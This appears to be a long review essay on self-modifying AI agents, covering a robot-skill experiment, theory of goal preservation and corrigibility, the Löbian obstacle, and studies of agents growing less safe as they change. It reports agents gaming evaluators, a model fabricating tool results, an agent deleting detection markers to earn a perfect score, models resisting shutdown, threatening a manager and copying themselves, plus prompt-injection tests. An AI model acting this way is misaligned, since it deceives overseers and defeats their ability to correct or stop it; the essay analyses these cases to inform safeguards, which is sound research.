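One obstacle was the phrase "top shelf", because the robot's vision models could find shelves but not tell which was the top one. The agents tried to work it out with geometry, and the resulting skill grew to 3,056 lines with 33 adjustable thresholds. All 27 attempts to fix two recorded failures solved the same one and left the other unsolved. Wang, Dorchen and Jin worry about this pattern of special cases, which also makes code harder for its own author to understand. A model that interprets images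 and language together identified the right shelf in all four views that Wang tried. The agents' own models were of this kind and had been given pictures of the failures, but they could pass on their interpretations only by writing code. After a person suggested using such models for the robot, the agents registered them where the robot's skills never called them.

The length of the task was another obstacle. An improvement to one step matters only if the robot reaches that step and then completes the rest:

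gain in task success = chance of reaching the step × gain at the step × chance of completing the later steps

For example, suppose a task has fifteen steps and every step except the tenth succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the tenth step's success rate by 20 points would raise success on the whole task by only 0.9 points. The robot would also reach the tenth step in just 13% of attempts, so the agents would have little evidence about how to improve it. In the later rounds of the actual experiment, 57% of fridge attempts failed at the first step, and 51 of the 57 accepted changes concerned perception, which comes first. One improvement to grasping did hold up in repeated tests on new scenes, but the robot failed at all 60 tasks it attempted afterwards.

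The tests were often wrong or too noisy. One evaluator counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. The agents learned to park the robot almost exactly at that distance, even though the arm could not grasp the object from there, and 276 of the recorded successes lie between 0.849 and 0.850 metres. When Wang's system repeated 36 comparisons in which the old and new skills had given different results, 16 did not reproduce the original outcome. The system's memory was also unreliable. It treated 88 proposals containing requests for new models as ordinary code changes and recorded them as failed ideas. On one problem, the agents declined 15 times to try again because they believed that a request was already on file.

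People made 113 repairs to the testing system, about two for each of the agents' accepted changes. The experiment's rules reserved this work for people, so the study does not show that agents are unable to repair their own evaluators. When the agents declined to change a skill and explained why, they often identified a real bug in the tests.

Wang proposes letting agents edit the evaluators too. A separate test would replay past decisions under each proposed change to see which ones would change. Someone would still have to decide which of the changed decisions were right, and the basis for that judgment would become the new fixed standard. The tests used for hyperagents were also fixed.

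Wang acknowledges that a single run can establish little. The experiment used one simulator, one kitchen layout and three main tasks, with no comparison with other systems. The language model and the testing system both changed during the experiment, so their effects are hard to separate, and a stronger agent or more computing power might have succeeded. Coding agents have done much better elsewhere. Wang cites ENPIRE, a system with which they achieved near-perfect success on dexterous tasks with real robots. ENPIRE has a separate module that automatically resets the scene and verifies the result, so better evaluation may explain part of the difference.

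## Would a self-modifying agent keep the goals its designers gave it?

An agent that overcame these limits might become very good at pursuing something its designers never wanted. The worry takes the form of a short argument:

1. A fully self-referential agent can change any part of itself, including its goal.
2. Each version of the agent writes the next, so later versions may differ greatly from the first.
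3. The designers examined and approved only the first version.
4. Therefore, the designers have no assurance that later versions will pursue the goal they approved.

The premises show that the agent could change its goal, but not that it would. Most people could burn down their own homes, but very few have a reason to. If something in the agent's design gives it a reason to keep its goal, the designers have some assurance that it will.

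### Why an agent might protect its goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives the best-known reply of this kind in *The basic AI drives* (2008). He argues that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions (the mathematical form of their goals) from modification. An agent has to judge any proposed change of goal by its current goal, and by that standard a future self with a different goal will usually do badly.

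In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to adopt the goal of burning them, and it then destroys what it used to value. An agent that foresaw this would refuse the change. But it would welcome a faster algorithm, because its future self could use the speed to pursue the same goal.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to the stored goal itself, for example if the agent wanted its own utility function to read zero for as long as possible. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show its opponents the change so that they would believe its threats. He considers the first two unlikely to matter. The third is more troubling because an agent with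 an ordinary goal could find itself in such a conflict.

The reply also depends on how the designers write the goal. Suppose a chess robot counts its wins in a memory register. If its goal is to maximize that number, the easiest method is to increase the number directly and stop playing chess. The robot would then have kept exactly the goal its designers wrote, even though they intended a different one.

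### Three ways to judge a change of goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into mathematics and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, the agent does two things at each step. It acts on the world, and it chooses the utility function or policy that it will use next. Each step earns a score, s, between 0 and 1, and later scores count for less:

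total value = s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number below 1. If every step scores 1, the total is 1/(1 − γ), which is the most any agent can get. With γ = 0.9, the maximum is 10.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type commands, including one that replaces its utility function with "return 1", which gives a perfect score whatever happens on the board.

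Suppose the agent scores 0.6 per step on average when it plays as well as it can, for a total of 6. After the switch it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so it would play carelessly and score only 0.1 per step by its original goal, for a total of 1. Whether it makes the switch depends on how it calculates the value of doing so:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the goal it will have at that step.
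- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current goal, but assumes that it will go on choosing moves as it does now.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its current goal and predicts how its changed self would actually play.

Counting from the first move after the switch, they get these results:

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Switches |
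| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove that each result holds in general. A hedonistic agent can never do better than to give itself the goal "return 1", because that goal gives the highest possible total. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in how they modify the agent, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its goal, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal for that original goal in the situations the agent actually reaches. The agent would not choose a worse policy, because doing so would lower the value of the future as it now judges it.

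They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological". The theorem is still useful because it shows that Omohundro's reply requires the agent to foresee the effects of changing itself and to judge them by its present goal. In theory, the Gödel machine's target theorem ensures both.

An agent that fails the second condition could be dangerous. Once a hedonistic agent has a guaranteed perfect score, it may care only about staying in operation to keep receiving it, which could make it hard to stop. Or it might be indifferent to being switched off. The theorems do not show which would happen, but Everitt and colleagues warn that designs based on reinforcement learning can create an incentive for this kind of self-modification.

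The theorem about realistic agents also does not cover everything an agent could tamper with. A realistic chess agent will leave its utility function alone, but it might reprogram the chess server to report victories it had not won. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Everitt and other colleagues later worked out when an agent has an incentive to interfere with the process that supplies its rewards, and which designs remove that incentive.

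### Small mistakes that grow

The realistic agent in these theorems always picks the best available option, which no real agent does. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect.

They considered an agent whose choices at the start may fall short of the best possible total by up to a small amount, ε. If the agent can modify itself, its expected loss at step t, measured from that step onwards, can be as large as:

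min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ))

If γ is again 0.9, the maximum total is 10, and an ε of 0.1 is a shortfall of 1%. The possible loss grows to about 0.8 after 20 steps and reaches 10 after 44, so the agent may achieve nothing as measured by its original goal.

This happens because the agent discounts the future. Losing everything from 44 steps ahead onwards would lower the total, as the agent values it today, by 10 × 0.9^44, or about 0.097. That is less than the 0.1 the agent might overlook, so it may accept a modification that ruins its later self. If an agent could not modify itself and its policy came within 0.1 of the best total at every step, it would never lose more than 0.1.

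Tětek and colleagues also studied an otherwise perfect agent with one of three kinds of mistaken knowledge: a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong picture of the world, or too strong a preference for early rewards. None of these errors grows with time. For example, if an agent's utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, the agent loses at most 0.2 in total from any point onwards. It still chooses perfectly according to its nearly correct utility function, so it never adopts a successor that it considers worse.

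These are worst-case results, and Tětek and colleagues do not expect every imperfect agent to deteriorate this badly. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody can step in to correct it. The growing loss also matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does. Designers might well care more, since they may introduce discounting just to make the agent's calculations manageable.

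### Keeping a goal is not the same as staying under control

Suppose the designers of the chess agent decide they would rather it taught beginners than won games. A teaching agent would let its pupils take back bad moves, and might score only 0.2 per step by the old goal, for a total of 2. The realistic agent expects a total of 6 if it keeps its goal, so it concludes that it should prevent the change. It used the same reasoning to reject "return 1", and so treats a correction from its designers like any other threat to its goal.

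Researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their realistic agents are not corrigible, and that a wrongly specified goal would therefore be hard to fix. They describe a similar problem with agents meant to learn their goal gradually from people. Depending on how designers implement the learning, a realistic agent may prefer to modify itself to stop learning, so that it keeps its current goal.

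Omohundro expected the same reasoning to make agents resist being switched off, since a chess robot can't win games without power. He also doubted that designers could solve the problem by forbidding self-modification. A capable agent might get around the ban by building a second program to do the forbidden work, or by adding an interpreted layer that it could rewrite without changing its own source code. *SurvAIval* (2026) lists experiments in which language-model agents have since copied themselves or sabotaged a shutdown script.

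Goal preservation therefore answers the original argument only if the designers got the goal right. If the goal was wrong, preserving it leaves them worse off than random drift would, because an agent that drifted might let them correct it.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes converting a goal into a version that accepts updates sent through designated channels. Roughly, the agent plans as if such an update would leave its goal unchanged. In the chess example, it would expect a total of 6 whether or not the designers sent the update, so it would gain nothing by blocking it. The designers would still have to keep control of the channels.

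### Can an agent trust a successor as intelligent as itself?

A realistic agent has to foresee what its modified self will do. This is easy if the modified self is a chess program that no longer aims to win at chess. It is much harder if the modified self is at least as intelligent as the agent, because an agent that could predict every decision of a better thinker would already think as well. The agent then has to argue in general terms that its modified self's decisions will be sound.

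*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that an agent that relies on formal proof has trouble making even the simplest argument of this kind. The agent has a safe fallback plan, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component, the suggester, proposes other actions. A verifier accepts a proposal only if it comes with a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. People can see that this design is safe because the agent either follows the fallback or does something provably no worse.

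Now suppose the agent wants to replace itself with a slightly faster version of the same design. It would like to approve the new version for the same reason:

1. The successor will either follow its fallback plan or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. Therefore, the successor will do at least as well as its fallback plan.

The difficulty is in the second step. If the successor uses the same axioms and rules, the agent has to prove that whatever its own system proves is true. In particular, it has to prove that if its system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 does not equal 1, this amounts to proving that the system is consistent, or free of contradictions. Gödel showed that a system of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

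Löb's theorem, which Steunebrink mentioned as a possible obstacle, shows that a system can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. To trust its successor's proofs, the agent would first have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the fallback, which would mean that the fallback is the worst plan available. The agent therefore cannot justify even an obviously harmless rewrite, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

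The designers might add the missing trust as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares show what goes wrong in a story they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a certain button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it sees no harm in waiting. The agent waits, finds itself in the same situation one step later, and reasons the same way, so it never presses the button.

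Both problems depend on how much an agent trusts its successor's proofs. An agent that cannot trust them cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. A self-modifying agent needs enough trust to accept good rewrites, but not so much that it accepts terrible ones.

Fallenstein and Soares apply the same analysis to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which also cannot prove the soundness of a successor that uses the same axioms. Its target theorem is also a problem, because carrying on with the current code means relying on a proof system that the machine cannot show to be consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so it might happen to lead the machine to the best possible action. Since the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. This casts doubt on whether it could prove even simple speedups worthwhile, which Schmidhuber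 expected to be easy.

### Partial solutions

The simplest remedy is to let each successor use a slightly weaker system than its predecessor. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so an agent that starts at level seven can approve a successor at level six, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent is at level zero and can't approve another successor.

A better method uses an endless sequence of systems, each of which can trust the next on claims that a checkable condition holds at every point in time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by then". Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total discounted utility can take this form if the agent can compute the utilities. An agent of this kind can justify rewrites of itself indefinitely.

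Other researchers have tried to weaken what the agent must prove or what it may change:

- *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting the parts of its code it may rewrite.
- *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) replaces the usual rules for reasoning about belief with weaker ones from which Löb's theorem does not follow.
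- *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) asks only for approximate trust in a successor over a limited time.

Another approach is to use agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, because Löb's theorem does not apply to them. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation. In the paper, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them, so that they repeat from one moment to the next like tiles on a floor.

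Their first theorem is that an agent choosing its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on what it does and not on how its code works. They find this unsatisfying because such an agent never has to trust a later self.

Their second theorem concerns an agent that chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but creates a new problem. For example, such an agent might have to press a green or red button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, its best choice is red, even though pressing green twice would earn more, so it has a reason to modify itself. The theorem excludes such cases by assumption. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because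 it has the agent simply believe that its own decisions are good.

Using probabilities does not remove every problem either. Fallenstein and Soares report that one earlier attempt to avoid the Löbian obstacle this way suffered from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Nobody has yet described an agent that can justify approving every obviously safe rewrite of itself without also being able to approve absurd ones. Demski and colleagues write that such theorems have "a long way to go" before they give designers much practical advice.

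### An agent that can no longer learn from correction

In the cases discussed so far, an agent escapes correction because its goal gives it a reason to resist. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that an agent could also become incorrigible without resisting, by changing the way it learns until correction no longer has much effect.

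Their example is an agent that learns from task rewards and human corrections. It gives weight to both at first, but then edits its learning rule so that the weight on corrections gradually shrinks, perhaps because corrections tend to lower its task reward. If the weight fell from 0.5 to 0.01, people would have to give about fifty times as many corrections to produce the same change. The agent would still accept every correction, and would look as competent and obedient as before on familiar tests.

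They describe two other ways an agent could reach the same result. It might simplify its internal concepts and lose one that it needs for understanding a correction, such as consent or deception. Or it might change its rule for accepting modifications so that it rejects any that would make it easier to teach. The argument builds on their earlier work on how self-modification can destroy an agent's ability to learn, but applies it specifically to human correction. They recommend testing an agent's response to correction directly, by giving it a fixed set of corrections and measuring how far its behaviour changes, including in cases the corrections did not mention.

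The evidence for the argument is thin. In what they call a toy example, Wang and colleagues compared a small classifier that stopped training at a set limit with one that continued well past it. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After both received the same corrections, the classifier that had trained for longer gained 0.0044 in accuracy on new cases, compared with 0.0050 for the other. The difference of 0.0006 is far smaller than the stated margins on these gains, 0.0033 and 0.0039. Neither classifier modified itself, so the experiment illustrates what a loss of teachability might look like but does not show that self-modification causes it.

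The reasoning is still plausible, and it exposes a gap in the theorems about realistic agents. Those theorems treat the goal as a separate component that the agent either replaces or leaves alone. A learning agent's response to correction may depend on many parts of the system, and a modification made to improve efficiency could weaken that response without changing anything the designers had labelled as the goal.

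### Is it still the same agent?

Asking whether an agent keeps its goals seems to assume that the same agent persists through all the changes. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that unrestricted self-modification undermines this assumption. We can say that a system has changed, rather than been replaced by another, only if something stays fixed during the change. For ordinary software, that fixed reference lies outside the system, for example in developers' records of each version. But a strongly self-modifying system could rewrite its own tests for what counts as itself.

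Perrier represents this with three mathematical operations, which update the system, distinguish its parts, and build its self-description from those distinctions. If the first two give the same result in either order, the distinctions and the self-description survive the update. If the order matters, the update changes the distinctions and generally the self-description too. Perrier compares the extreme case to the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", in which nothing outside the sentence fixes what it refers to.

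Perrier concludes that the identity of a strongly self-modifying system would depend on what an observer chooses to treat as fixed. This conclusion relies on a demanding definition of strong self-modification, in which an update disturbs every part that the system distinguishes. An agent that can change any part of itself doesn't have to change them all at once. If it replaces one component at a time, most of it stays fixed during each change. An observer can then trace the later versions back to the first, even though the first and last may have nothing in common.

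The arguments about goals also hold if the same agent doesn't persist. A realistic agent only predicts what will happen if a certain program runs in future, and judges that outcome by its present goal. It doesn't matter whether the program counts as the same agent, and Fallenstein and Soares treat future versions as part of the environment. Perrier's argument matters more for the designers. If they approved a particular system, they need a criterion for whether the approval still applies, and the agent should not be able to edit that criterion.

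### How well the models fit agents built on language models

Most of these results concern an agent with an explicit utility function that it maximises by comparing possible futures. A language-model agent instead has a goal written in its instructions, and the model's weights determine how it interprets that goal. In the Gödel Agent, the goal is text that the learning algorithm never replaces, and the model's weights are frozen. Such an agent can change what it prompts the model to do, but it cannot directly change the dispositions the model acquired in training.

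This makes an agent less likely to change its goal deliberately, but the goal could still change by accident. Suppose an agent keeps a summary of its instructions and shortens it from time to time. "Answer accurately, without consulting other models" might become "answer accurately", and every later version would work from the shorter text. An agent that edits its prompts without considering how the edits will affect its later behaviour is much like the ignorant agent in the theorems.

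The distinction between hedonistic and realistic agents has a practical counterpart in agents that can edit their own evaluators. Such an agent can succeed by making the tests easier, unless it has to judge each change by the old evaluator's scores rather than the new one's. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's fixed test for new reviewers follows a similar principle. Even then, the evaluator protects only what it measures, a limit that Moser and colleagues proved with their chain of programs.

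The result about imperfect rationality applies less directly. It assumes a small, known limit on the agent's errors, but language-model agents make frequent mistakes of every kind. The other assumption, that nobody can correct the agent, is also false for the research systems built so far, because their designers can stop a run, restore an earlier version or replace the model.

The Löbian obstacle does not stop current agents, because they don't try to prove their successors trustworthy. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that reasoning about the world by formal logic is unrealistic, but they expect advanced systems to use formal proof when those systems need very high confidence in some property of their successors' code. If so, the obstacle would return in the cases where designers most wanted a guarantee.

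Loss of teachability may be the easiest of these problems to imagine in a present-day agent. A coding assistant with a frozen model learns from its user mainly through saved notes. If it could rewrite the program that loads those notes, it might shorten the program to leave more room for the task, and lose some of the user's corrections as a result. The model and the stated goal would not change, and the user could keep adding corrections that the assistant would never read.

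## What has happened to safety when agents modified themselves, and where can limits be enforced?

In experiments, agents have become less safe as they changed, usually while their developers were measuring something else. In one case, an agent rewrote its own code in a way that defeated the test it had to pass. Most of the other evidence comes from agents that collected memories or tools without rewriting themselves, and in one experiment the changes made agents slightly safer. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue from logic that designers can guarantee a safety rule only by putting it where the agent cannot change it. This is good advice, but their proof does not quite establish it, and an agent can still get around a rule it cannot change.

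### An agent that removed the evidence

The clearest example of self-rewriting gone wrong comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the context became very long, its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as ordinary text without calling the tool. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds when it had run none.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether the agents could solve this problem by rewriting themselves. Whenever an agent used a tool, its code added markers to the record. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. Each agent worked on three programming tasks and could score up to 2 points on each, one for not imitating tool use and a second if it also used tools in every call to the model.

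One agent averaged 1.67 out of 2 points. Its ancestors had improved the record of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented result when no tool had run. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers used in the test to detect invented tool use, although its instructions told it not to change them. The model could therefore still invent tool use without being detected.

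Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this objective hacking, or raising a score without solving the underlying problem. (The Gödel Agent did something milder when it raised its score by calling a stronger model.) They had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and found objective hacking more frequent when the agents could see them, though they give no rates. Hiding the functions evidently helps but is not enough. The agent with the perfect score did not need to see or edit the functions, because it could edit the records they relied on.

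The edit looks more like routine tidying than sabotage. According to a comment in the new code, it uses a structured format instead of text markers. The code does not show whether the model foresaw the effect on the test, and a reviewer looking for malice might have approved the change. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no evidence of malicious behaviour in any of their agents. Because this was one agent in one run, it shows that self-rewriting can defeat a test, but not how often that will happen.

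### Agents that changed without rewriting themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured safety before and after four other kinds of change. It uses "misevolution" to mean an agent's own development leading to unintended harm.

| What changed | How it changed | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A fixed procedure trained models on tasks they had generated | Safety scores fell for every model |
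| Memory | A coding agent summarised strategies from its past work | It refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4% |
| Tools | Agents wrote a tool for one task and could reuse it on another | On average, 65.5% of cases ended unsafely |
| Workflow | A fixed search program rewrote the steps that an agent followed | It refused 5.6% of harmful requests, down from 36.3% |

None of these agents rewrote its own improvement procedure. The tool-writing agents came closest, because they added code to themselves. The workflow was also code, but a separate program called AFlow rewrote it. The coding agent with a memory only accumulated text.

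AFlow kept changes that improved results on ordinary programming problems and produced a harmless-looking workflow that wrote three answers, then selected from them. When the researchers gave this workflow harmful requests, the selection step could select a more detailed answer that was also more dangerous. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed a fake message.

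The decline could be gradual or sudden. When Shao and colleagues tested models every 10 steps during 200 steps of self-training, safety fell little by little. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds. It then refunded a customer who had made an unreasonable request, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. A check at round 50 that found nothing wrong would have given no warning of this.

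Some of the tests did not measure change over time. In the main test of customer-facing agents, the researchers wrote the agents' memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, an agent whose memories associated reassurance with success told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. The test shows that misleading memories can produce dangerous advice, but not how often an agent would form such memories on its own.

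In another test, Shao and colleagues inserted malicious code into popular software projects and asked models to turn the projects into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the 371 samples. When told to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0%. An agent that never modified itself would have the same weakness, so this result is more about the ability to review code than about self-modification.

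### The same tests on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the memory and tool tests on eleven newer models. In the customer-service cases, ten of the models gave no unsafe responses without the memories, and the eleventh gave them in 10% of cases. With the memories, ten of the eleven gave unsafe responses in 90% or 100% of cases. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave none in any of the four subjects, with or without memories. So learning from past success does not have to make an agent unsafe in this way.

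The sales cases are harder to interpret, because most models responded unsafely in 40% to 80% of them even without memories. In the tool tests, 24% to 56% of reuse cases ended unsafely, and the models accepted 82% to 95% of the malicious projects.

Safety reminders in the prompt had uneven effects. One reminder cut Gemini-3-Pro's acceptance of malicious projects from 95.0% to 2.7% but left Seed-OSS-36B's at about 89%. In the memory test, a reminder cut GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses from 100% to zero in sales but left it at 100% in service. Two other models did worse on sales with the reminder than without it.

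Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested agents that could edit their own core instructions. For 48 hours, agents built with the open-source program OpenClaw used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each agent had a text file of basic instructions, called a SOUL file, which it could change in response to what it read. Agents based on more capable models edited their files, and an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1 was especially active. Agents that began with strict safety instructions were much less likely to edit them.

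The researchers then gave the edited file from one MiniMax agent to four models and tried 30 attacks on each, using web pages with hidden instructions. Three of the models resisted slightly more attacks than before, and the number that succeeded against the fourth, Qwen3-32B, fell from 16 to 10. Liu, Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the content of Moltbook, where 34 of the 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness. An agent that read posts recommending blind trust might have become less resistant. The result also depends on one file from one agent, but it is a useful counterexample to the idea that self-modification always makes agents less safe.

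### Changes that come faster than people can check

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues warn that systems like hyperagents could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret". The Darwin Gödel Machine was still slow enough for a person to read every change. Its main run on SWE-bench produced 80 new agents in about two weeks, or fewer than six a day.

Suppose instead that a system changes itself every ten minutes and that a reviewer needs half an hour to understand each change. The system makes 144 changes a day, and a reviewer working eight hours can check 16, so checking them all would take nine full-time reviewers. If the system changed itself twice as often, it would take eighteen. Checking a random sample would save time, but later changes often build on earlier ones, so a reviewer who has skipped some may not understand the rest.

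The OpenClaw agents stored what they had learned in notes, logs, Python code and instruction files. Liu, Yu and colleagues point out that this makes the agents' development harder to monitor, since a reviewer who checked only the SOUL file would miss changes elsewhere.

An agent that is trying to help could still accumulate mistakes faster than anyone can find them. Slowing it down gives people time to find those mistakes, but does little against an agent that deceives its reviewers about what it is doing.

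Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, are more concerned with agents that resist control. They argue that people have less control over AI with "self-referential cognition", the ability to represent and reason about its own states and decisions, which does not require it to rewrite any code. People cannot easily verify such an agent's reports about itself, so the reports may mislead them. An agent that knows it is in training may behave as its trainers want so that they will not modify it, then behave differently once people are using it. An agent that learns its operators plan to shut it down may try to stop them. In one test the paper cites, a model processing company email inferred that it was going to be shut down and threatened to expose a manager's sensitive personal information.

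An agent needs some information about its own situation to resist a shutdown deliberately, but that information does not give it a motive to resist. Wang, Li and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100,000 trials in which agents overrode shutdown mechanisms to finish their tasks. This fits Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep running. These examples therefore support caution about agents that understand their situation and have goals that conflict with correction. The examples do not show that the ability to rewrite code makes an agent hostile, although it would give a hostile agent more ways to act.

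### Can a safety rule survive in code that the agent can rewrite?

Suppose an agent's code contains the rule "never delete a user's files", along with a checker that rejects any change to the rule. If the agent can rewrite all its code, one edit could disable the checker and the next could delete the rule. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang state the general point as Corollary A1, which has three parts:

- For any safety rule written in the program, some series of self-modifications rewrites it.
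- A checker inside the program cannot rule this out, because some series of self-modifications rewrites the checker too.
- An unconditional guarantee therefore needs a boundary outside the program that the program cannot write to, such as separate control software, hardware or an institution.

The corollary follows from their theorem that a self-modifying program can reach every possible source code. Both show only that a change is possible, not that a particular program, with its own improver and checker, will ever make it.

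Suppose the checker in the example also rejects changes to itself. If it works perfectly and every edit has to go through it, every later version of the agent will have the same checker, and the rule will last indefinitely, even though the agent could in principle rewrite the code that contains it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang remark that an evaluator restricts which changes a system makes, but not which ones it could reach. The theorems on goal preservation similarly describe agents that could change their goals but have no reason to. The corollary therefore shows that writing a rule into the code doesn't guarantee that it will last, but not that every such rule will eventually disappear.

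Real agents seldom meet the conditions in this example. An agent with access to a command line may be able to overwrite a file without going through the checker, and checkers have bugs. Even a very unlikely failure becomes probable if the agent changes itself often enough. If each change independently has a probability p of removing the rule, the chance that the rule is gone after n changes is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

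After 1,000 changes, this is about 63% if p is one in 1,000 and about 1% if p is one in 100,000. A boundary that the agent cannot write to reduces p to zero for the text of the rule.

### What the boundary has to withstand

A rule that an agent cannot edit can still lose its effect if the agent can edit the inputs to whatever enforces it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent left the checking functions alone and changed the records they read. In the memory experiment, the model's weights and any safety training they contained stayed the same, but refusals fell by 45 percentage points because the model now had summaries of past strategies in its context.

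Designers therefore have to protect the inputs as well as the rule. For instance, the program that runs the tools could keep its own record of every call somewhere the agent cannot access. The agent could then change its own logs without affecting the test. The inputs to a language model are harder to protect, because an agent cannot learn from experience without changing some of what the model reads.

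The boundary must also withstand the program's permitted actions. An operating system might stop an agent from deleting files but allow it to replace their contents with blanks. The agent might find a bug in the software that confines it, or persuade someone to give it more access. Corollary A1 does not show how to build a boundary that survives such attempts.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang overstate their result when they conclude that human and institutional oversight is the natural boundary, and at present the only one. File permissions and separate computers can also be out of a program's reach, and they mention control software and hardware in the corollary itself. People have to set these up and maintain them, but they don't have to approve every action for the boundary to hold. Human oversight also has weaknesses, since people get tired and can believe a misleading explanation.

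### The safeguards and what they cost

Isolation limits the damage an agent can do while it runs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran hyperagents in containers (closed-off software environments) with restricted files, no general internet access, and limits on time, memory and computation. This works well for an agent solving benchmark problems. But an agent that books flights or answers email has to reach the outside world, so its designers must open the container at the points where mistakes can hurt someone. Isolation also doesn't ensure that the agent is safe to use once it leaves the container.

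Limits on what the agent may edit can block specific tricks. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine could not have removed the markers if the code that wrote them had been read-only. Its instructions forbade the change, but nothing enforced those instructions. However, designers have to foresee which parts need protecting, and every useful agent needs some parts that it can change.

Human approval works best when reserved for a few important decisions. Wang, Li and colleagues propose requiring it for changes to an agent's objectives or reward functions, for system upgrades and deployment, and for access to critical infrastructure. If about 5% of the 144 daily changes in the earlier example fell into these categories, one reviewer could easily check them all. But some procedure would have to sort the changes first, and it might well have classed the removal of the markers as routine. Zhang,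 Yuan and Zhang add that the approval system itself must be out of the agent's reach and that outsiders should audit it periodically.

Logs let people find out what went wrong and restore an earlier version. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive recorded every agent's ancestry, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to a particular edit. But a log cannot prevent damage, and it is useful only if the agent cannot alter it and somebody reads it.

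Fixed evaluators prevent an agent from lowering the standard it is judged by, but that standard may leave out safety. AFlow judged workflows by their results on programming problems, so it did not detect the fall in refusals. Testing harmful requests in every round would have revealed it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest including safety among the evaluation criteria, though agents might then learn to game the safety test as well. Keeping some tests for the end makes such gaming easier to detect. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this with their final test tasks, but acknowledge that agents could still game the tasks used during the run.

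These safeguards differ in how much they limit self-reference. A container or an outside log can leave all the agent's own code editable, but each read-only component or fixed evaluator makes the agent less fully self-referential, if one counts it as part of the agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept this trade-off, writing that the fixed parts of their system improved stability and safety but limited "full self-modifiability". Zhang, Hu and colleagues mention making such a limit permanent, with an unmodifiable part that would evaluate the rest of the system and could halt it.

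Judging by the experiments with hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, keeping some parts fixed has reduced agents' ability only slightly so far, at least when those parts were well designed. The loss could grow if agents improved so much that a fixed test no longer distinguished good changes from bad ones. Even then, the designers could replace the test between runs without giving the agent permission to write to it.
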